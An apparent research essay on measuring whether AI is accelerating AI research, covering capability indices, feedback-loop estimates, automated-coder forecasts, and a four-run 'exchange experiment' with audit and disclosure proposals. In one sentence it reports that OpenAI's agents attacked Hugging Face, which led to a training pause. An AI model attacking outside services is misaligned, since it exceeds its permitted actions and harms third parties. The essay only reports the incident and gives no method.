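A different mix of tests might give a different answer. Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that outside estimates put Mythos Preview on the usual trend of Epoch AI's index, but on Anthropic's version of the index the model represented about six months of progress in two months. His best guess is that Anthropic's version has more coding and agentic tasks, and he gives it more weight because those skills would drive a feedback loop. The mix matters, since Epoch AI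 scores Astra at 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167.

METR's time horizon, another measure, became hard to estimate just as agent use began to grow quickly. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Anthropic says the horizon has been doubling roughly every four months, down from every seven months. But METR could report only that Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours, because it had almost no tasks longer than that to test the model on.

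Anthropic's criterion for its own research is a sustained doubling of the pace of progress, attributable to AI. On Epoch AI's index, this would mean about 30 points a year. The jump on Anthropic's index was faster, but it lasted only two months, and its cause cannot be determined from capability scores alone.

### How strong the feedback loop is

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate directly whether AI's contribution to research is large enough to sustain an acceleration without more people or chips. They multiply three quantities, and progress keeps accelerating if the product is above 1:

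returns to research × growth in research effort per ECI point × ECI points per unit of software progress

The returns to research are the r of the growth model. Cunningham and colleagues set them at 1, because they take both software efficiency and research input to have grown about threefold a year. A unit of software progress here is a factor of 2.72, or one unit of the natural logarithm, and is worth about 6.5 ECI points. A tenfold gain in efficiency is therefore worth 15 points. For the product to exceed 1, each extra ECI point must raise research effort by at least

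1 / (1 × 6.5) ≈ 15 per cent

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure at about 9 per cent, based on the uplift that AI engineers have reported since coding agents appeared. The product is then 0.59, so an acceleration would fade unless developers kept adding people and chips. The loop would still have a substantial effect, because if each improvement led to another 59 per cent as large, the total would eventually be 2.4 times the original improvement.

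The 9 per cent figure depends on how accurate the reported uplift is. Growth of 9 per cent per ECI point multiplies effort by 3.6 over 15 points (about a year of progress), which is close to what Anthropic's staff claimed. If AI had only doubled their productivity over those 15 points, the figure would be under 5 per cent.

The 15 per cent threshold is just as uncertain. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Anson Ho believes, the returns to research roughly double and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, so the same 9 per cent would be enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. But research input may have grown much faster than threefold lately. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If input has grown faster, the same software progress implies lower returns and a higher threshold.

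Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a method that doesn't rely on surveys. In a simple model, the growth in research effort per ECI point equals the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers, multiplied by a factor of about 0.15 to 0.3. That factor reflects how far a better model can substitute for more copies of a worse one. To reach the 15 per cent threshold, a developer would have to spend half its research budget on running AI if the factor is 0.3, and all of it if the factor is 0.15. They found no data on what developers spend.

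In a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors describe the calibration as a very loose first draft. They are least certain about how better models affect the rate of algorithmic progress, and they do not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The paper also allows for a narrow acceleration, in which AI improves quickly at optimising algorithms but not at most economically valuable work. This would show up as faster progress on a coding-heavy index than on a broad one, but one model is too little evidence that it is happening.

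### Why activity can climb while the trend holds

Amdahl's law applies to organisations as well as to code. If writing code took a third of a project's time and became eight times as fast, the whole project would go only 1.4 times as fast. At Anthropic, human code review has already become a bottleneck as Claude writes more code. OpenAI expects the tasks that AI does worst to take up a growing share of its researchers' time.

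The need for compute weakens the effect further. Even if the claim of fourfold output is accurate and covers all research labour, research input only doubles with compute held fixed, assuming that labour and experiment compute have equal weight in research and an elasticity of substitution of 1. OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday lead to about the same result. If each were worth a human workday, total labour would be 4.1 times what people supply alone.

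Doubling research input would at first double the rate of software progress. Software progress of threefold a year contributes about 7 of the 15 ECI points gained annually, and larger training runs account for most of the other 8. The doubling would therefore raise the index's growth from 15 points a year to about 22. If this had begun in April 2026, it would have added about 3 points by September, less than the 4-point gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra. Even 3 points is too much to expect by then, because a better training method adds nothing to the index until a developer has trained a model with it. An unchanged trend in September 2026 is therefore weak evidence against a real research uplift.

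Anthropic's twofold criterion is much harder to meet. Doubling the total from 15 to 30 points a year without extra hardware growth would require software to contribute about 22 points instead of 7. Research input would have to triple, which takes nearly ten times the labour under the same equal weighting. With an elasticity of 0.5, no amount of labour would be enough.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that the feedback in AI self-improvement can become strong enough to amplify itself before anyone sees an acceleration. It also argues that progress can be rapid without this amplification if researchers are productive for other reasons.

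### Why growth in experiment compute prevents attribution

OpenAI reports that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, rising alongside the adoption of its coding agent, Codex. But OpenAI notes that it also acquired many more chips, so the rise is not good evidence that research has sped up. Epoch AI earlier estimated that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year and leading developers' staff two- to threefold, which implies that compute per employee grew by a factor of 1.3 to 2 a year. Better algorithms, which reduce the compute each experiment needs, would further increase the number of experiments per person.

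The same ambiguity would affect a real acceleration. Suppose software progress sped up from 3-fold to 4-fold a year. With returns of 1.2, research input would have to grow about 3.2-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold. The developer in the earlier example, whose labour doubled each year while experiment compute grew 3.1-fold, could get there in two ways:

- Experiment compute grows 5-fold a year, and AI contributes nothing.
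- Experiment compute grows as before, and AI assistance raises the growth of research labour from 2-fold to 3.2-fold a year.

The capability scores would be identical. In practice, developers have added chips and agents in the same months, often because a better model brought in the revenue that paid for both.

OpenAI's restrictions on Astra in August 2026 provide limited evidence of how much researchers want compute. When new security rules limited work on the model, the compute used for reinforcement learning on models of its class fell by 59 per cent within a week. Work on other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed compute. Researchers evidently had more experiments waiting than chips to run them on, as one would expect if compute limits research. This backlog could also mean that agents had made new experiments so easy to set up that demand for chips had outgrown supply.

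### From coding uplift to a date

The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's group, needs to estimate how much AI helps with coding because it forecasts when AI will take over that work. Its milestone is the automated coder, an AI so good that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group used to extrapolate METR's time horizon, but nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, so in 2026 it gave most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the leading company's software engineers.

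An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the simplest version of the method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

time left = doubling time × log2[(final uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median estimates are a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a final uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the automated coder arrives in about May 2028. The following table changes one estimate at a time.

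| Assumption | Months to an automated coder |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 |
| Present uplift 4, as Anthropic's staff reported | 13 |
| Present uplift 1.04, Kokotajlo's rough lower bound | 44 |
| Doubling time 3.5 months | 15 |
| Doubling time 10 months | 42 |
| Final uplift 32, as in the group's full model | 25 |

The doubling time is the hardest of the three to justify. In Anthropic's surveys, reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus 1 grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. The group lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose 5 months partly out of deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

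The group argues that exaggeration by staff matters little if it stays constant. This is true if everyone reports twice the real gain, because the ratio between the two surveys stays the same. But subtracting 1 from the uplift makes the early figure very sensitive to other errors. If the real uplift in the first survey was 1.1 instead of 1.25, the gain grew thirtyfold, and if it was 1, the doubling time is undefined.

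The full model also uses time horizons and company revenue, and for Kokotajlo all three methods gave nearly the same date. This agreement makes him somewhat more confident, but it is modest evidence because he chose the inputs for all three by judgement, and the group admits that its existing views may have influenced such choices. His colleague Brendan Halstead thought the model was too confident, and lowered its probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70 to 60 per cent, and by January 2035 from nearly 90 to 80 per cent.

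Coding uplift is also larger than research uplift. Kokotajlo puts coding uplift at 2 but cites a private estimate of 1.7 for all AI research labour. If labour and compute have equal weights, a labour uplift of 1.7 gives a research uplift of 1.3. In the growth model, this would initially raise software progress from threefold to about 4.2-fold a year. That increase is smaller than the gap between published estimates of the ordinary rate.

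The dates assume that developers go as fast as technically feasible, which they did not do in 2026. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Training also takes time. The group recently changed its model so that better software takes effect only after a new training run, and it now forecasts somewhat slower progress after the automated coder.

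## Designing a test that separates software from hardware

Forecasters rely on staff surveys because no developer has published a measurement that separates better software from more chips, and estimates from public data are too uncertain to replace one. The training-time test was meant to measure this directly, but it compares an old run with a new one after both the software and the hardware have changed, so the two training times aren't enough to determine how much each change contributed. Adding two more runs solves this problem.

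### The exchange experiment

A developer's recipe is everything it could move to another cluster: the model design, training code, data and settings. In an exchange experiment, the developer picks a target capability, such as a score on a set of test questions, and trains a model to reach it with each combination of old or new recipe and old or new cluster. The times in this example are invented.

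| | Old cluster | New cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Old recipe | 64 days | 16 days |
| New recipe | 32 days | 8 days |

Along each row the recipe stays the same, so any difference comes from the hardware. The new cluster is four times as fast with either recipe (64/16 and 32/8). Down each column the hardware stays the same, and the new recipe takes half as long (64/32 and 16/8). The two factors account for the whole change:

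64 / 8 = 8 = 4 (hardware) × 2 (software)

Someone who knew only that training time had fallen from 64 days to 8 would see an eightfold drop, twice what the original test required, but could not tell that the hardware alone was enough to pass. If the recipes are eighteen months apart, the software gain is 1.6-fold a year, the ordinary rate that the hinge-questions post cites.

Counting the operations in each run splits the software factor into algorithmic progress and systems gains. For example, the old recipe might need 1.6 times as many operations as the new one, while the new code gets 1.25 times as many useful operations per second from the same chips. Algorithmic progress is then 1.6, the systems gain is 1.25, and the software factor is their product, 2.

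Developers usually use better hardware for longer or larger training runs, and fixing the capability also prevents this. Epoch AI estimates that longer training accounted for about a third of the growth in scale since 2018.

The developer doesn't have to complete all four runs. With the same batch size, a recipe makes the same number of adjustments to the model on either cluster, so after a full run on one cluster, engineers can time a day's training on the other and calculate how long the full run would take. Finding out how long each recipe needs takes more work. Developers shrink the adjustments towards the end of a run, and the model improves noticeably as they do, so a long run stopped early looks worse than one planned to be short. Each recipe needs perhaps three runs of different planned lengths so that the developer can interpolate to the exact target.

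Suppose the old recipe reaches the target with 1 per cent of Grok 3's compute, or 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. At 40 per cent utilisation and an H100 rent of $2.74 an hour, running each recipe once would cost about $10 million, and running each three times about $30 million. Epoch AI gives a projection that OpenAI would spend about $9 billion on research and development compute in 2025, so the experiment would have used about 0.3 per cent of that budget.

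The test would overstate the gain from software if the old recipe were poorly tuned for the new cluster. For example, if nobody adapts its settings and it takes 20 days there instead of 16, the software factor on that cluster rises from 2 to 2.5, although the new recipe is no better. Gundlach and colleagues had this difficulty with SGD, an older optimiser. They found it nearly impossible to scale a Transformer with SGD at batch sizes above 128, but they cite later work in which the right settings almost closed the gap between SGD and its usual replacement, Adam. Both recipes should therefore get the same tuning budget. The test questions should also be newer than both recipes.

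Testing each improvement separately would be cheaper, but Gundlach and colleagues found that the combined savings didn't equal the product of the individual savings, so the developer has to swap whole training recipes.

### When the new recipe needs the new chips

In the first example, the hardware and software factors are independent, but with real recipes and chips they often aren't. Suppose the new recipe does most of its arithmetic in a 4-bit format that only the new chips can run at double speed. Training with this recipe on the new cluster now takes 4 days instead of 8, and the other three times stay the same.

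The hardware factor is then 4 with the old recipe and 8 with the new one. The software factor is 2 on the old cluster and 4 on the new one. Training has become 16 times as fast, but 4 × 2 explains only a factor of 8. The missing factor is the interaction:

(16 × 32) / (64 × 4) = 2

In the first example, the same calculation gives 1. An interaction of 2 comes from the recipe and the chips together, because neither produces it alone. An analyst could split it evenly, which gives 5.7 for hardware and 2.8 for software. But the hinge question is whether AI can improve inside existing data centres, so the relevant software factor is the one on the old cluster, 2. Using the new cluster's factor of 4 would attribute to software a gain that also required new chips to be manufactured.

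Sometimes the new recipe won't run on the old cluster, perhaps because the model doesn't fit in the older chips' memory. The developer can then report a joint gain but can't report a software gain on existing hardware.

### Repeating the exchange

One exchange measures how much software improved between two dates. Measuring acceleration requires at least three recipes, so that the improvement over one interval can be compared with the improvement over the next. This needn't take years, because developers archive their code. A developer that still has the data and the old chips can recreate its past recipes and run them now.

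The developer also has to record how many research staff and how much research compute it used in each interval. Research compute should include the chips that run AI agents as well as those that run experiments. If a developer buys a hundred thousand chips and uses them to run AI researchers, any acceleration that follows is partly due to hardware.

The next table shows two invented histories. Developer A's research compute grows 3.1-fold a year and its staff twofold. Developer B grew at the same rates but has stopped adding compute or staff. The last column applies the growth model, assuming returns to research of 1.2 and software that was improving threefold a year before the freeze.

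| Year | Software gain at A | Software gain at B | Gain expected at B without more help from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3-fold | 3-fold | 2.2-fold |
| 2 | 3-fold | 4-fold | 1.6-fold |
| 3 | 3-fold | 6-fold | 1.4-fold |

The two developers' software improves equally in the first year. A's software improves threefold every year, as expected from its growing staff and compute. But B's gain is 1.4 times what would be expected from its inputs in the first year, 2.5 times in the second and 4.3 times in the third.

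Developer A's history rules out only an acceleration, so AI may still have helped. Ideas might have become harder to find than the model assumes, with AI making up the difference. At developer B, human researchers might have raised one year's gain without AI's help by making a discovery as important as the Transformer. Three consecutive years of rising gains are harder to explain that way, but attributing them to AI would still require separate evidence, such as a controlled trial.

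Most real developers will fall between A and B, with research inputs and software gains both speeding up. An analyst then has to calculate how much of the software speedup the inputs explain. That depends on the returns to research, for which central estimates run from about 0.8 to 1.9. A year in which inputs grow no faster than before is much better evidence, because interpreting it relies less on the model.

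### How developers divide research compute

The size of a developer's final training runs is a poor guide to its research compute. GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 once experiments are included. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024 and was projected to spend nearly twice that in 2025.

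In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared three developers. For OpenAI, they used an earlier Epoch AI estimate, which combined press reports of the company's total spending with the estimated cost of training the models it released. The other two, the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the compute used to train those companies' released models and converted it to dollars, assuming a rent of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour.

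| Developer | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs | Largest possible rise in other R&D compute from ending final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 11% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 29% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 14% |

The last column follows from the shares. If OpenAI had cancelled every final run in 2024 and given the chips to its researchers, their compute would have grown by only 11 per cent. A developer with OpenAI's split therefore can't produce a large hidden rise in experiment compute by training fewer models. It could still produce one by reassigning chips that serve customers, so a constant stock of chips doesn't guarantee constant experiment compute.

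These shares are uncertain. One video model, Hailuo 02, makes up about 40 per cent of MiniMax's estimated training bill, and its cost could be anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without MiniMax's video models, the company's share falls to about 12 per cent. Z.ai's total leaves out hardware the company owns, so its true share is probably lower than the table shows. The shares are also of dollars spent, not operations performed. Experiments tend to waste more of each chip's time than final runs do, so the split of operations is different. Denain and Wu have data for only one period per company, so they can't test Whitfill and Wu's assumption that the split is stable over time.

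No leading developer seems likely to have a history like B's. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

### Cheaper substitutes

Five other methods cost less than a full exchange or need less cooperation from a developer. Their costs are based on the same H100 rental price and utilisation as before.

| Method | Cost | Main bias | Who can do it now |
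|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours to a fixed capability | Almost nothing | Mistakes faster chips for better software | Anyone, for the few models with published figures |
| Repeated runs on frozen hardware | $2 million for a month on 1,024 H100s | Misses gains that need newer chips | Anyone who keeps the chips |
| Old recipes at several scales | From $20 for a run of 10^19 FLOP to $19 million for one of 10^25 | Small runs miss methods that pay off only at scale | Outsiders for open recipes, developers for their own |
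| Research trials with capped compute | Mostly researchers' time | Short tasks may not resemble real research | Developers, with outside help |
| Natural experiments | Little | Other things change at the same time | Anyone |

Measuring training runs in chip-hours removes the effect of a larger cluster, since a run on twice as many chips for half as long uses the same number of chip-hours. In the first exchange example, suppose the old cluster has 10,000 chips and the new one has 20,000, each twice as fast. The old recipe takes 640,000 chip-days on the old cluster, and the new recipe takes 160,000 on the new cluster. That is a fourfold reduction, and dividing it by 2 to account for the faster chips gives the correct software factor, 2.

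The 4-bit recipe shows where this goes wrong. It takes 80,000 chip-days, an eightfold reduction. An analyst who compares the chips in a format that both support attributes a factor of 2 to hardware and the remaining factor of 4 to software. An analyst who rates the new chips in 4-bit arithmetic attributes a factor of 4 to hardware and only 2 to software. Only the exchange shows that the gain available on the old hardware is a factor of 2.

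Freezing the hardware, as the NanoGPT speedrun does on a small scale, avoids this adjustment. But engineers write new recipes for new chips and gradually stop tuning code for old ones, so the method increasingly understates software progress. Using an old target also limits what the test can show. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training needed to reach GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year, but that rate may not hold for capabilities that GPT-2 never had.

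Retraining old recipes at several scales shows whether a gain depends on the size of the run. Outsiders can only afford small runs, and Gundlach and colleagues warn that important methods may look unimpressive at that scale. Some might even do worse than the old method in a small run but better in a large one.

A research trial measures the effect of AI most directly. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing people, AI systems and mixed teams on the same research tasks. Capping each team's compute at two different levels would also test whether research labour can make up for missing chips. It can if AI helps just as much under the lower cap, but not if most of the benefit disappears. Whitfill and Wu had to infer this from company data that mixed researchers with operations and product staff. A trial would still need repeating, and Chan and colleagues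 caution that results are hard to compare over time because the human participants differ.

Developers with little compute are a natural experiment in how far good ideas can replace chips. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in one year as MiniMax and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI. But the comparison measures catch-up rather than progress at the frontier, so even if the smaller companies' software improves just as fast, that wouldn't show that compute is unimportant for research. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's claim that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models.

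The training pauses of 2026 are weak evidence for separating software progress from hardware growth. If software improves threefold a year, it improves by only about 4 per cent during a two-week pause like OpenAI's, which is less than the uncertainty in one MLPerf result. Pausing training also doesn't stop research, because the chips go to other work, as most did when OpenAI restricted Astra. A useful natural experiment would need research compute to stay flat for at least a year while researchers kept working.

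### What a developer would have to disclose

Several groups have already called for part of this information. METR recommended in 2025 that the US government measure how far leading developers have automated their research. Epoch AI has proposed a standard list of AI research tasks, modelled on the US government's O*NET database of occupations, so that developers can use the same terms to describe where AI helps. Cunningham and colleagues say the three most important gaps in the data are how fast algorithmic efficiency grows inside the companies, how the companies divide their research spending, and how much AI contributes to technical advances.

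Chan and colleagues offer the most extensive set, with 14 metrics. Three of them fit the exchange experiment: yearly gains in compute efficiency, the number of researchers, and the distribution of compute between activities. They note that efficiency figures alone aren't enough to tell why efficiency improved. They also point out that automating the last task people still do might speed up progress dramatically but barely change the measures of automation, which is a good reason to measure the software gain itself.

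At a minimum, a developer would have to disclose:

- the four training times from each exchange, with the type and number of chips, the number format and the operations performed;
- the target capability and the test results, for runs of at least two sizes;
- the yearly growth of research compute, divided between experiments, AI agents and final runs;
- the yearly growth of research staff, leaving out sales and product staff;
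- the compute behind any teacher model or synthetic text in the recipes.

Companies would find the compute figures the hardest to release. Chan and colleagues rate the distribution of compute as highly sensitive because it shows competitors a company's resources and how productively it uses them. They also note that many frontier developers stopped disclosing even pre-training compute in 2024. But the test requires only growth rates. A developer could report that its research compute grew 2.1-fold, for example, and show the underlying amounts only to an auditor.

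The auditor could be a group such as METR or the UK's AI Security Institute. It could pick one of the four runs at random, watch the developer repeat it, and compare the reported chip-hours with job records and cloud bills. An outside check matters because companies may have reasons to misreport. Chan and colleagues worry that companies might understate automation to avoid government intervention, while a company raising money might prefer to overstate it. Share offerings would provide another check. Stock-market filings have been Denain and Wu's best source, and they expect more when OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic go public.

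Chan and colleagues also suggest that governments collect sensitive figures in confidence and publish industry totals. Totals would work badly for this test because they could combine one developer's rising software gains with another's growing compute, and the two series have to come from the same company.

### What each result would justify

| Observed pattern | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|
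| Training time falls between an old run and a new one, with no exchange | None about software |
| The new recipe is faster than the old one on the same cluster | Software progress between two dates |
| The new recipe is faster only on the new cluster | A joint gain from software and hardware |
| The yearly software gain is steady while research inputs grow steadily | Software progress without acceleration |
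| The software gain and the growth of research inputs both rise | Acceleration with an uncertain cause |
| The software gain rises for one year and then falls back | A temporary boost or a single discovery |
| The software gain keeps rising while research inputs are flat | Software-only acceleration, probably from AI |
| The same pattern, and a capped-compute trial finds a large research uplift | Software-only acceleration caused by AI |

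### The rewritten bet

The replacement is a bet that by 30 September 2028 an outside auditor will have confirmed that software progress at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind was at least twice as fast in 2027 as in 2025. The auditor must also have confirmed that growth in that company's research compute and staff doesn't explain the difference.

The developer recreates its training recipes as they stood on 1 January of 2025, 2026, 2027 and 2028. It trains models with all four on chips it already had in January 2025, then repeats the runs on its newest cluster. The 2025 recipe reaches the test's two targets with about 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. With three run lengths for each recipe, and if recipes improve threefold each year, the runs on the old chips would cost just under $100 million, or 0.2 per cent of OpenAI's compute commitment for 2026.

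"Twice as fast" means twice as many doublings of software efficiency. If software became 3 times as efficient in 2025, it must become 9 times as efficient in 2027. The threshold is high so that measurement errors can't change the bet's outcome. With an error of 20 per cent, a true threefold gain could be measured as anything from 2.5-fold to 3.6-fold, still far below ninefold. The gain in 2027 must also be at least as large as in 2026, to exclude a boost that is already fading.

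For the bet to succeed, research compute and research staff must each have grown no faster in 2026 and 2027 than in 2025, unless a randomised trial with capped compute finds that teams with AI make at least twice as much progress as teams without it. In the growth model, an uplift of that size could account for the whole rise. Given OpenAI's spending plans, the bet would probably need the trial.

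The bet is void if:

- none of the three developers has agreed to take part by 30 June 2027;
- the newest recipe can't run on the January 2025 chips;
- the auditor finds that the older recipes got less tuning than the newest one;
- the two targets disagree about whether progress doubled;
- the developer can't account for the compute behind a teacher model or synthetic text;
- the developer stopped most of its research, and not only its training runs, for more than 60 days in any of the three years.

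The bet fails in every other case where the threshold isn't met. It has no condition on nanometres, because the same chips run all four recipes.

2025 is an imperfect baseline because progress that year may already have been unusually fast. Developers were still scaling up reinforcement learning for reasoning, and coding agents had begun to help. A fast baseline makes a bet on acceleration harder to win, so a loss would be weaker evidence against acceleration than a win would be for it.

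The bet will most likely be void because no developer agrees to take part. Outsiders could then run a smaller version on rented H100s, using the best openly published recipe from each January and targets that need a tenth of the compute. This version would cost under $10 million and could show whether published methods are improving faster, but not whether developers' secret methods are.
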